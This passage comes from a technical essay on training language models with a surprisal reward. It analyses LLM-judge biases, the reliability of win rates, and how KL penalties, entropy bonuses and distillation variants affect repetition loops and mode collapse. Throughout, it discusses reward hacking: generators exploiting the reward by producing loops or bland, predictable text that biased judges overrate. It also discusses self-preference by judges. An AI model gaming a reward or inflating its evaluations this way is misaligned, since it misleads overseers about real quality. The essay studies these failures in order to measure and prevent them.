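Gains against different opponents are hard to compare, because a model that already wins 92.8 per cent of the time has little room to improve. The *Bradley–Terry model* puts them on a common scale by assigning each model a strength $s$ and assuming that model A beats model B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. A win rate of 53.3 per cent means that CME multiplied Llama's strength by 53.3/46.7, or 1.14. This increase predicts win rates of 93.6 per cent against the pretrained model and 45.5 per cent against Gemma, both close to the actual figures. All three rows are consistent with the same small improvement.

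Some of the paper's other win rates aren't consistent in this way. When Gorbett and Shirazi trained the same Llama checkpoint with RENT, which rewards a generator's own confidence, the resulting model roughly tied with the starting checkpoint, winning 50.5 per cent of comparisons. It should then have beaten the pretrained model about 93 per cent of the time, but they report 67.0 per cent. The judges' preferences may not be consistent across opponents, or the comparisons may have used different settings. Gorbett and Shirazi also state in their limitations section that there were no RENT runs, so these figures need checking.

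A weak opponent can make a model look better than it is, even when the result is statistically strong. CME's 71.4 per cent win rate came from comparing a pretrained Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the same model without CME training. CME clearly improved the model but left it a poor assistant. Its win rate against Gemma 3 1B rose from 7.0 to 13.2 per cent, while Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 22.6 per cent.

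### Whether the judge shares the verifier's taste

If an LLM judge gives extra credit for predictability, its verdicts partly repeat the surprisal reward instead of checking it.

Two earlier studies found such a preference. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and compared its scores with those of human experts. The table shows the average perplexity, under a GPT-3 model, of the summaries at each coherence score.

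| Coherence score | Perplexity when GPT-4 gave the score | Perplexity when experts gave the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts' scores barely varied with perplexity, whereas GPT-4's top-rated summaries were much more predictable than its low-rated ones. Unlike the experts, GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores when the original article was predictable, which has no obvious bearing on the quality of the summary.

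Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on, sorted them by the difference in perplexity, and compared each judge's choices with the human votes. Four of the six models in their main test favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a follow-up. Whether a judge had written the response itself made little difference for most judges.

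This suggested that judges might overrate their own output, a tendency called *self-preference*, because it is predictable to them. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5 per cent of the time, but when they preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. Wataoka and colleagues, who proposed the explanation, couldn't test it on GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

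Work from 2026 shows that predictability is only part of the explanation for judges' biases:

- In January, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between answers in English and in other languages. For one specialised judge, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Adding the answer's language improved the prediction, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.
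- In April, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs passed tests that a computer could check. Among the programs each judge found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failures as those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, the ratio was only 1.03.
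- In August, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attached false and true labels to sets of story ideas. Telling a judge that a set was its own, instead of another model's, raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Predictability can't explain a difference between identical sets.

The August study by Chae and colleagues also found no self-preference without labels, after they controlled for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, the models had picked the ideas from a fixed list of pre-written sentences, so the study provides little evidence about how judges respond to predictable prose. Blind comparisons avoid the effect of labels anyway.

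More importantly, these studies examine why judges favour their own work or a particular language, so finding other causes doesn't show that judges ignore predictability. Awuni and colleagues measured the association between predictability and winning after controlling for estimated quality, length and model family. When a response's predictability to the judge, relative to its opponent's, was one standard deviation above average, its odds of winning were 15 per cent higher. That would raise a 50 per cent win rate to 53.6 per cent. The association may not be causal, because predictable responses could be better in ways the controls missed.

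An effect of that size could account for CME's entire gain on the two instruction-tuned generators. It is much less likely to account for the 71.4 per cent, which would require a difference of more than six standard deviations if the effect kept growing at the same rate. The comparison is rough because Awuni and colleagues tested older open models, while Gorbett and Shirazi averaged the verdicts of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those two judges mostly agreed, but they would also agree if they shared a preference for predictable text.

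Human ratings of the same pairs are a better check for the judge's bias than restricting the comparison to pairs with equal surprisal. If better answers are more predictable, which is a premise of the case for CME, that restriction would remove real improvement along with the bias.

LLM judges' preference for predictable text probably doesn't extend to loops. Yoon and colleagues' LLM judge gave low quality scores to the repetitive responses that their direct likelihood bonus produced. Fluent, bland prose is the greater risk, because an LLM judge may overrate it and a repetition count won't detect it.

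Judges can also differ from readers for reasons unrelated to low perplexity. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people and a set of LLM judges compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model. The LLM judges favoured the reasoning model in 98.3 per cent of pairs, but people gave it only 55.2 per cent of their votes. For one pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the LLM judges and the people preferred different models. R1's win rate was 95.0 per cent with the LLM judges and 42.9 per cent with people. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under one of the judges, so low perplexity doesn't explain the preference. The researchers had chosen these judges for their agreement with human ratings of older stories, so a judge that passes such a test can still fail on new text.

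### Length and formatting

LLM judges tend to favour longer responses, and according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), so do reward models, which give each response a single score. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges chose responses with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did on the same 30 pairs.

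A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. In simplified form, the evaluator fits

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{1 - P(\text{win})} = a + b\,d$$

to the judge's verdicts, where $d$ is the difference in length, $a$ is the advantage at equal length and $b$ is the effect of extra length. Setting $d$ to zero gives the adjusted win rate. Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.30$ for every 100 extra words. A generator whose responses are all about 100 words longer than its opponent's then wins about 60 per cent of the time, but would win only 53 per cent at equal length.

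Gorbett and Shirazi used the prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 but reported win rates without the benchmark's length control. Length could therefore explain part of CME's gains, although the long answer about Canberra lost to a much shorter one.

Length control can remove the advantage a longer answer gains by including more useful information. It can also hide collapse. Suppose 20 per cent of a generator's responses loop to the token limit and always lose, while the rest are of normal length and win 55 per cent of the time. The raw win rate is 44 per cent, but the fitted effect of length will be negative, so the adjusted rate will be higher and could be close to 55 per cent. Reporting both rates would reveal the problem.

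### Why a win rate can rise as variety falls

Each verdict compares one response from each model, so no verdict depends on whether a generator would give the same response again. If $w(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats the opponent's response, a generator's expected win rate on a prompt is

$$W = \sum_y p(y)\,w(y).$$

The win rate, like the surprisal reward, is an average over responses, so a generator can also maximise it by always giving the single response most likely to win.

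Suppose a generator is equally likely to write any of three stories for a prompt, which a judge would rate 6, 7 and 8. After training, it always writes the best one. This beats two of the starting checkpoint's stories and ties with the third, so if a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 2.5/3, or 83 per cent. The average story has improved, but everyone who uses the prompt now gets the same one. Olmo 3's stories changed in a similar way, winning nearly every comparison with the base model's but becoming much less varied.

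Drawing random samples instead of greedy responses doesn't reveal whether a model's responses are all alike, because the judge still sees only one response from each model at a time. A judge could compare a set of eight responses from each model and choose the more useful set. That would make any similarity within a set visible, though the judge might still overlook it.

A win rate exposes collapse when the fault is visible in a single response and common enough to lower the rate noticeably. If a share $f$ of responses loop and always lose, and the rest win with probability $w$, the win rate is $(1 - f)w$. With $w$ at 55 per cent, loops in 10 per cent of responses lower the win rate to 49.5 per cent, a drop of about three standard errors. Loops in 2 per cent lower it by only 1.1 points, which is too small to notice, but a repetition count would find the 16 or so looping responses among the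 805.

The opponent also affects what a judge can detect. A vague reply that would suit almost any question should lose to a specific and correct answer, but it may tie with an equally vague one. If the starting checkpoint already gives generic replies, comparing against it might not reveal the problem.

### A sound protocol

These steps would make win rates more informative for a generator trained on surprisal.

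1. Compare the trained generator with its exact starting checkpoint. Save the starting checkpoint's responses and reuse them throughout, so that only the trained generator changes.
2. Add a strong outside opponent, ideally one that users might choose instead. The generator should still win reasonably often, because a model that wins 5 per cent of the time can improve considerably before the number moves much.
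3. Test several checkpoints, including some from well after the reward levels off. Choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors of 1.8 points, the highest score would overstate the truth by about 2.7 points on average, as much as CME's gain on its instruction-tuned generators.
4. Judge each pair in both orders. Report how often the winner changes, and give both the raw and the length-controlled win rates.
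5. Collect human ratings on a random subset of pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, enough to reveal a large gap between people and the LLM judge. Confirming a three-point gain would take at least 1,100 pairs. Each pair needs several readers, because tastes differ. In the short-story study, two readers chose the same story only 51.9 per cent of the time.
6. Report diversity across several samples per prompt beside every win rate.

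## KL penalties and entropy terms

When a generator loses variety, developers usually add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards variety directly. If the generator is rewarded for low surprisal, a KL penalty at the usual strength mostly delays collapse, but an entropy bonus of the right size turns the method into distillation.

### The best generator under a KL penalty

With reward $r(y)$, reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, training maximises

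$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible generator is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p^*).$$

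The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is zero only when $p = p^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to imitating a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

If the reward is the verifier's total log-probability, then $e^{r/\beta} = q^{1/\beta}$, and

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

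At $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution we would get by sampling one response from each model and keeping the pair only if they match. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model's response would have to match ten separate samples from the verifier.

In the earlier example, the verifier gave three acceptable responses probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

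| $\beta$ | First | Second | Third | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 1$, variety rises slightly because the two models assign high probability to different responses. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, one response has almost all the probability.

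The KL penalty slows the generator's movement away from the reference model but does not correct the reward. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, the trained generator produces the one with lower surprisal under the verifier more often at every value of $\beta$, even if it is the worse response. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults, such as a tendency to give generic answers.

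### Choosing the coefficient

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as the KL coefficient $\beta$. For a surprisal reward, a suitable $\beta$ depends on how the trainer scales the reward, so a value that worked elsewhere may be far too low or too high.

Length matters most. The three responses in the table differ by less than half a nat in total surprisal, but real responses can differ by far more. In an earlier example, the stock reply totalled 3.6 nats and the real answer 24. Suppose the reference model gives stock replies like that one with probability one in a million, and real answers like that one otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a stock reply by $e^{20.4}$, or about 700 million, so more than 99 per cent of responses become stock replies. $\beta$ would have to be about 1.5 for real answers to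 be as common as stock replies.

If the reward is the average per token, the target for a response of $n$ tokens becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y)^{1/(\beta n)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.04$, the exponent is 25 for total surprisal. With averaging, it is 1.25 for a 20-token response and 0.06 for a 400-token one. Averaging therefore makes the penalty much stronger when comparing long responses of equal length, but it doesn't remove the advantage a long loop has over a shorter answer.

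GRPO divides a group's rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not rescale a penalty in the loss, so the penalty's effective coefficient is roughly $\beta\sigma$. In the first GRPO example, where $\sigma$ is 0.37, a coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.015. If training shrinks $\sigma$ a hundredfold, it acts like 0.00015. The penalty therefore becomes relatively weaker as the generator's responses become more alike, unless they become identical.

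A large KL coefficient can limit learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in both theory and experiments, that a KL penalty preserves diversity when the base model is already capable, but somewhat reduces training accuracy. With a weak base model, the penalty can prevent useful learning. The same conflict appeared when a stronger penalty restored the quality of constrained answers but removed nearly all the benefit of training.

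### Whether the penalty is small inside a loop

There is a further reason to doubt that a KL penalty prevents repetition. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations often estimate the penalty for each token as

$$\beta\,\bigl(\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

Once the generator is in a repetition loop, the reference model also predicts the next copy, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities is close to zero, even if the reference model would never have started the loop.

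Measurements by Chen and Wang (2026) in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* support this. They fed eleven instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences and short structured passages repeated up to 200 times. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of the repeated token were above 6.5 in ten of the models and above 9.7 in five. Log-odds of 6.5 correspond to a probability of 99.85 per cent, or a surprisal of 0.0015 nats. Since the generator's own probability can't exceed 1, the penalty on such a token is at most $0.0015\beta$, or $1.5\beta$ for a thousand of them.

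The same thing happens with loops that arise naturally. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), researchers cut off a student model's repetitive responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them. The teacher kept up the repetition in 93 per cent of cases. A reference model has a different role from a teacher, but it too has to predict what follows a loop it didn't write.

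Two other papers reach conclusions that seem to conflict with this. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that collapsed reasoning incurs a KL cost that grows at least in proportion to its length. The proof assumes that the generator differs from the reference model at a constant fraction of positions. A loop violates this assumption because the two models differ mainly where the loop begins. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) argues that the divergence is large exactly where a medical reasoning model repeats itself. But it compares that model with one that has extra information and gives the repetition a much lower probability. The divergence is at least 1.8 nats if the generator gives repetition a probability of 0.9 and the comparison model gives it 0.1, but it may be zero if both give it 0.99.

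The generator still incurs a KL penalty for entering a loop. Suppose the reference model loops in a share $\ell$ of its responses. If a generator always loops, and its responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's looping responses, its total divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/\ell)$, however long the loops are. The table compares this divergence with the reward from the earlier invented example, in which a 400-token loop lowered average surprisal from 1.2 to 0.08 nats, a gain of 1.12. The comparison assumes that the reward is negative average surprisal, that all loops get the same score, and that all ordinary responses get the same score.

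| Share of loops before training | Total divergence if every response loops | $\beta$ at which half of responses loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (the pretrained Qwen student) | 3.2 nats | 0.36 |
| 0.22% (GPT-2, sampling from all tokens) | 6.1 nats | 0.18 |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.08 |

Most responses loop at the optimum when the coefficient is below the value in the last column. All three values exceed 0.04 and are far above the 0.001 in the run where a direct likelihood bonus led to repetition. *DeepSeekMath* also averages the penalty over each response's tokens, so the penalty for entering a loop shrinks as the loop gets longer. Training might never reach the optimum in the last row, because a generator that loops once in a million responses would probably never produce a loop for GRPO to reinforce.

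The argument is therefore right about established loops but incomplete, because a KL penalty can discourage the first few tokens of a loop, when the reference model still gives other tokens more probability. It does this better if the generator rarely loops to begin with. The penalty is poor at ending a loop because it shrinks as the repetition continues. For penalties applied while sampling, Chen and Wang prove that a bounded penalty can leave a model unable to escape a loop, while one that grows fast enough with each repetition ends it.

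A direct penalty on repetition avoids the problem. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which presents a family of mathematical reasoning models, subtracted a repetition score between 0 and 1 to limit the drift that can follow when training omits the KL term. The penalty was heavier when the repetition began earlier, and training became more stable. Such a penalty works only on repetition that the detector recognises, and it does nothing about generic answers.

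### Why variety can disappear at the optimum

Even when loops are absent, a KL-regularised objective can favour a single response. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses, $a$ and $b$, under the optimum:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The ratio between two responses' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward 0.01 higher multiplies the reference model's ratio by about 22,000 in favour of the higher-reward response. Collapse is then the objective's optimum, so a better training algorithm would only reach it sooner. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, so a good response that was rare before training remains rare.

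Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed this kind of failure in practice. They trained Qwen and Phi models on correct answers with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a penalty based on the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. With all five, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to a loss of distinct solution methods, and prove that for any fixed coefficient, a large enough gap in reward between the best and second-best solution methods puts nearly all the probability on the best.

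That theorem doesn't show that every coefficient fails, since a larger $\beta$ raises the reward gap required. In the three-response example, where the two best rewards differ by 0.13, $\beta$ must fall below about 0.027 before the first response has 99 per cent of the probability. The experiments are stronger evidence that ordinary penalties can fail. However, their reward was correctness, and an abrupt loss of accuracy may have causes other than lost variety.

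A reward with only two values avoids this sharpening in principle. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest. Without a KL penalty, a generator that always gives the same valid response scores as well as one that varies among all of them. With the penalty, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its invalid responses removed and the valid ones in their original proportions.

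A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and Dymetman argues that a low coefficient then leads to collapse anyway. One toy example has three valid responses and two invalid ones. The first generator gives a valid response 93 per cent of the time and keeps the valid responses in their original proportions. The second gives a valid response 98 per cent of the time, but it gives the same response 88 per cent of the time. If training could reach only these two, the second would score higher whenever $\beta$ was below about 0.064, because its extra five percentage points of validity would outweigh its extra divergence.

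This suggests combining a KL penalty with a capped surprisal reward. If every response within an acceptable range of surprisal gets the same reward, the reward no longer favours the most predictable one, and the KL penalty can preserve the reference model's proportions within the range. Neither term has both effects alone. CALIF, which uses such a range, kept its quality without a KL penalty, but its evaluation did not measure variety across samples.

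### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) divides the reward into true quality plus an error, and proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. A generator can then get an arbitrarily high average reward by producing a few responses with enormous errors, while its KL divergence stays near zero and its average quality is no better than before. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

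They note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A surprisal reward has an upper bound of zero, so a generator averaging 1.2 nats per token can gain at most 1.2 nats per token. However, the guarantee for light-tailed errors doesn't apply, because the error in a surprisal reward isn't independent of quality. The repetition that earns loops a high reward also makes them bad text.

In one experiment, they searched for strings that a reward model called Starling overrated, and the best had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference model. Using it in 1 per cent of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence for a tiny gain in reward, whereas raising the share of loops from 0.22 to 1 per cent adds only about 0.007 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects well against nonsense that the reference model would hardly ever write, but only weakly against faults that model already has.

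### A strong penalty in distillation

The clearest practical success comes from distillation, with much larger coefficients. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained students on mathematical proofs with a teacher, SU-01, that can write more than 100,000 tokens for one problem. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the students' responses grew rapidly and many hit the length limit. Repetition also increased in one of the students, Intern-S2-Preview. One response printed in the paper gives the correct answer and then repeats the same self-check 972 times.

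He and colleagues masked the teacher's scores on the special tokens that end the reasoning and the response, so the teacher could no longer directly discourage stopping. They also added a KL penalty toward the initial student, with a coefficient of 0.5. Masking alone delayed the growth in truncation, but truncation still rose sharply late in training. The penalty alone reduced truncation to nearly zero. The table gives scores for Intern-S2-Preview.

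| Training | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| Distillation with masking | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Distillation with KL penalty | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| Both changes | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

The table has no row for unmodified distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the changes. He et al. also chose the checkpoint with the best scores on AIME and AnswerBench, which can hide a decline later in training. The truncation curves are better evidence that the penalty stabilised training.

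The penalty probably worked because the initial and trained students assigned different probabilities to stopping. If the initial student ends a finished answer with probability 0.8 and the trained student with probability 0.01, their divergence at that position is 1.5 nats. The penalty is therefore already substantial when a student runs on past the end of its answer, before any loop begins. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, however, most of Stable-OPD's improvement came with the worked solutions and little with the penalty.

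Too strong a penalty limited what the student learned. For another student, GLM-4.7-Flash, the ProofBench score rose from 30.8 to 37.2 with a coefficient of 0.5, to 39.7 with 1.0 and to 38.0 with 1.2. The three results are close enough that the best coefficient is uncertain. With a coefficient of 1.0, a Gemma student improved from 25.5 to 34.2 on ProofBench but fell from 68.8 to 67.5 on AnswerBench. He et al. suggest that Gemma's very different tokenizer made the transfer harder.

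The same coefficient would do less for a surprisal reward. In distillation, the optimum with a KL penalty is

$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

In distillation, the exponents on the teacher's and initial student's probabilities sum to one, so the target is a compromise between the two models. With a surprisal reward, the exponents are $1/\beta$ on the verifier's probability and 1 on the initial model's. These always sum to more than one, so the target is sharper than a compromise. At $\beta = 0.5$, distillation raises the teacher's probability to the power 2/3, while the surprisal reward squares the verifier's probability.

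### Entropy bonuses

The missing ingredient is entropy. The identity for the surprisal reward also applies to the reference model. Rearranged, it becomes a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025):

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{ref}}) = H(p) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that the reference model finds probable. If we add a separate entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$ to a total-surprisal reward, the optimum becomes

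$$p^*(y) \propto \bigl[q(y)\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\bigr]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With no KL penalty, this is $q^{1/\alpha}$, the verifier's distribution at temperature $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ then gives the verifier's original probabilities, because the objective is the same as in distillation. When $\alpha = 1$, the exponents sum to one for any $\beta$. If the reward is averaged over tokens, the entropy bonus must also be divided by the sequence length.

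*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that such terms prevent mode collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. This is a very weak guarantee, since that probability can be tiny. In the first table, the third response has a probability of 0.00002 at $\beta = 0.04$, so it would probably not appear in a thousand samples. GX-Chen and colleagues note that entropy terms also allow collapse when the coefficient is small.

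Too large an entropy bonus damages coherence instead, because it rewards all variety equally. Suppose ten good next tokens share 99 per cent of the verifier's probability and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 1 per cent. Setting $\alpha = 2$ replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, which gives the bad tokens 76 per cent of the total. A KL penalty avoids this problem because its second term discourages tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability.

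### Adding variety where the teacher is uncertain

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* tries to restore variety more selectively. It reports that only 6.8 per cent of tokens from an ordinarily distilled student came at positions where its entropy was at least 1 nat, compared with 18.5 per cent for the teacher. Several continuations may be reasonable at such positions.

Their method, EOPD, keeps the usual reverse KL loss and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, which is about 15 to 20 per cent of positions. The added term penalises the student for assigning low probability to any token that has high probability under the teacher. To save memory and avoid unlikely tokens, the method uses only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at each position.

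The table shows results averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of eight responses was correct.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| With entropy bonus | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| With forward KL everywhere | 30.2% | 51.1% |
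| With forward KL where the teacher is uncertain (EOPD) | 31.7% | 50.7% |

The entropy bonus kept entropy about as high as EOPD did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain positions. Higher entropy therefore doesn't ensure that a student spreads its probability over the right alternatives. The bonus barely reduced accuracy here, and EOPD didn't reduce it on average. The case for restricting forward KL to uncertain positions is weaker, because a student trained with it at every position solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. Two of the four sets contain only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on that set by 3.3 points.

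For a 4-billion-parameter student on six sets of problems, EOPD raised average accuracy by 1.8 points and success within eight attempts by 5.1 points. We would expect the second gain to be larger if the method preserved alternative solutions. Using EOPD with a surprisal reward would require the verifier's probabilities for tokens the generator didn't choose. These are easy to obtain if the two models share a tokenizer, but CME's character matching doesn't supply them.

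### Mixing divergences and limiting length

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse KL by distilling Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Reverse KL gave 2.5 points higher accuracy on average, but when training used responses of up to 4,096 tokens, it also drove entropy close to zero and made responses much longer. With the 4B teacher and the student's own rollouts, the reverse-KL student averaged 8,189 tokens on one set of mathematics problems, just under the 8,192-token limit. The forward-KL student averaged 2,031 tokens and was only one point less accurate.

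Reinforcement learning on correct answers then reversed the ranking. The reverse-KL student's accuracy fell from about 45 per cent to 36, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40 to 45. A student with very low entropy samples few alternatives to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues also trained on a weighted mixture:

$$L = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p).$$

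An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL still led to very long responses. Giving forward KL most of the weight kept length and entropy stable and preserved most of the accuracy of pure reverse KL.

Their second remedy, an *entropy-gated length curriculum*, keeps reverse KL but starts with short responses. It raises the length limit only while the student's entropy on separate test prompts stays above a threshold. The student therefore gets little training on the long continuations where repetition tends to develop. The table shows averages over four sets of problems, with several attempts at each problem.

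| Teacher and method | Average accuracy | At least one correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fixed limit of 4,096 | 36.4% | 48.3% | 8,185 |
| Qwen3-4B, curriculum | 40.0% | 54.1% | 2,688 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed limit of 4,096 | 36.6% | 49.2% | 8,190 |
| Qwen3-8B, curriculum | 40.2% | 51.8% | 2,793 |

With the 8B teacher, however, the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 52.5 to 45.0 per cent on AMC 2023, a set of contest problems. Nearly all the gain in average accuracy came from one set, MATH500. Still, the curriculum would be easy to try with a surprisal reward, since it changes only the length limit and needs no extra scores from the verifier.

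Forward KL can also be unstable. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) studies a form of self-distillation that caps the forward-KL loss on individual tokens to prevent extreme updates. In the repetitions it examines, most of the teacher's probability of breaking the repetition was on tokens where the cap reversed the direction of the update. The cap therefore removed the correction that would have ended the repetition.

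Replacing the reverse KL *penalty* with a forward one is a different change, and a less effective one than its reputation suggests. With a forward penalty toward the reference model, the optimum is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)},$$

where $c$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the three responses have probabilities of 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, compared with 0.71, 0.28 and 0.02 under the reverse penalty. The third response survives better, but the first is just as dominant. At $\beta = 0.01$, the first response takes 97 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a forward-KL penalty need not preserve all the good responses.

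### Rewarding novelty

Evol-RL, a method for training without labels, rewards a response for matching the majority answer and adds credit if its reasoning differs in meaning from that of the other responses in its group. The majority vote is essential, because a bonus for difference alone would favour nonsense.

Adding such a novelty bonus to a surprisal reward could make repetition worse. Suppose seven responses answer a question normally and the eighth loops. The loop has the lowest average surprisal and also differs most from the rest, so both terms reward it. The bonus would discourage loops only once they were common. A trainer would need to withhold the bonus from responses that fail a separate quality check. Agreement with the majority answer can't serve as that check for open-ended prompts, because they have no majority answer.

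GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. Two responses are equally common at the optimum when

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a reference probability of 0.2 needs a reward 0.09 higher than one with 0.5 to become equally likely. Experiments with language and chemistry models reportedly increased variety with no loss of quality. This also depends on a reliable test of which responses are good, which low surprisal does not provide.

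Huang and colleagues build variety into the prompts. Before training, a separate language model lists several approaches to each problem. The generator is trained on each approach in its own group of rollouts, and an extra loss term keeps any one approach from improving much faster than the rest. Training remained stable where the five other training methods collapsed, and accuracy was up to 13.4 points higher than the baselines for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. The method requires a list for every prompt and a way to recognise correct solutions. For stories, the lists could specify different plots or narrators, but rewarding low surprisal could still make every story with a given plot the same.

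## Several verifiers and judges

Another common response to a flawed reward is to use several models, either as verifiers that jointly supply the training reward or as judges that check the generator after training. The generator can learn to exploit a mistake that all the verifiers share, whereas one shared by all the judges only distorts the measurement.

### Mean, minimum and disagreement

The simplest reward from $J$ verifiers is their average log-probability for a response:

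$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ln q_j(y \mid x) = \ln \prod_{j=1}^{J} q_j(y \mid x)^{1/J}.$$

Averaging log-probabilities is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the verifiers' probabilities. Suppose one verifier gives a token a probability of 0.5 because of a quirk in its training data, and two others give it 0.001. The combined probability is 0.008, so the generator gets little reward for exploiting the quirk. But if all three verifiers give a looping token a probability of 0.98, the combined probability is 0.98, and the generator is still rewarded for looping.

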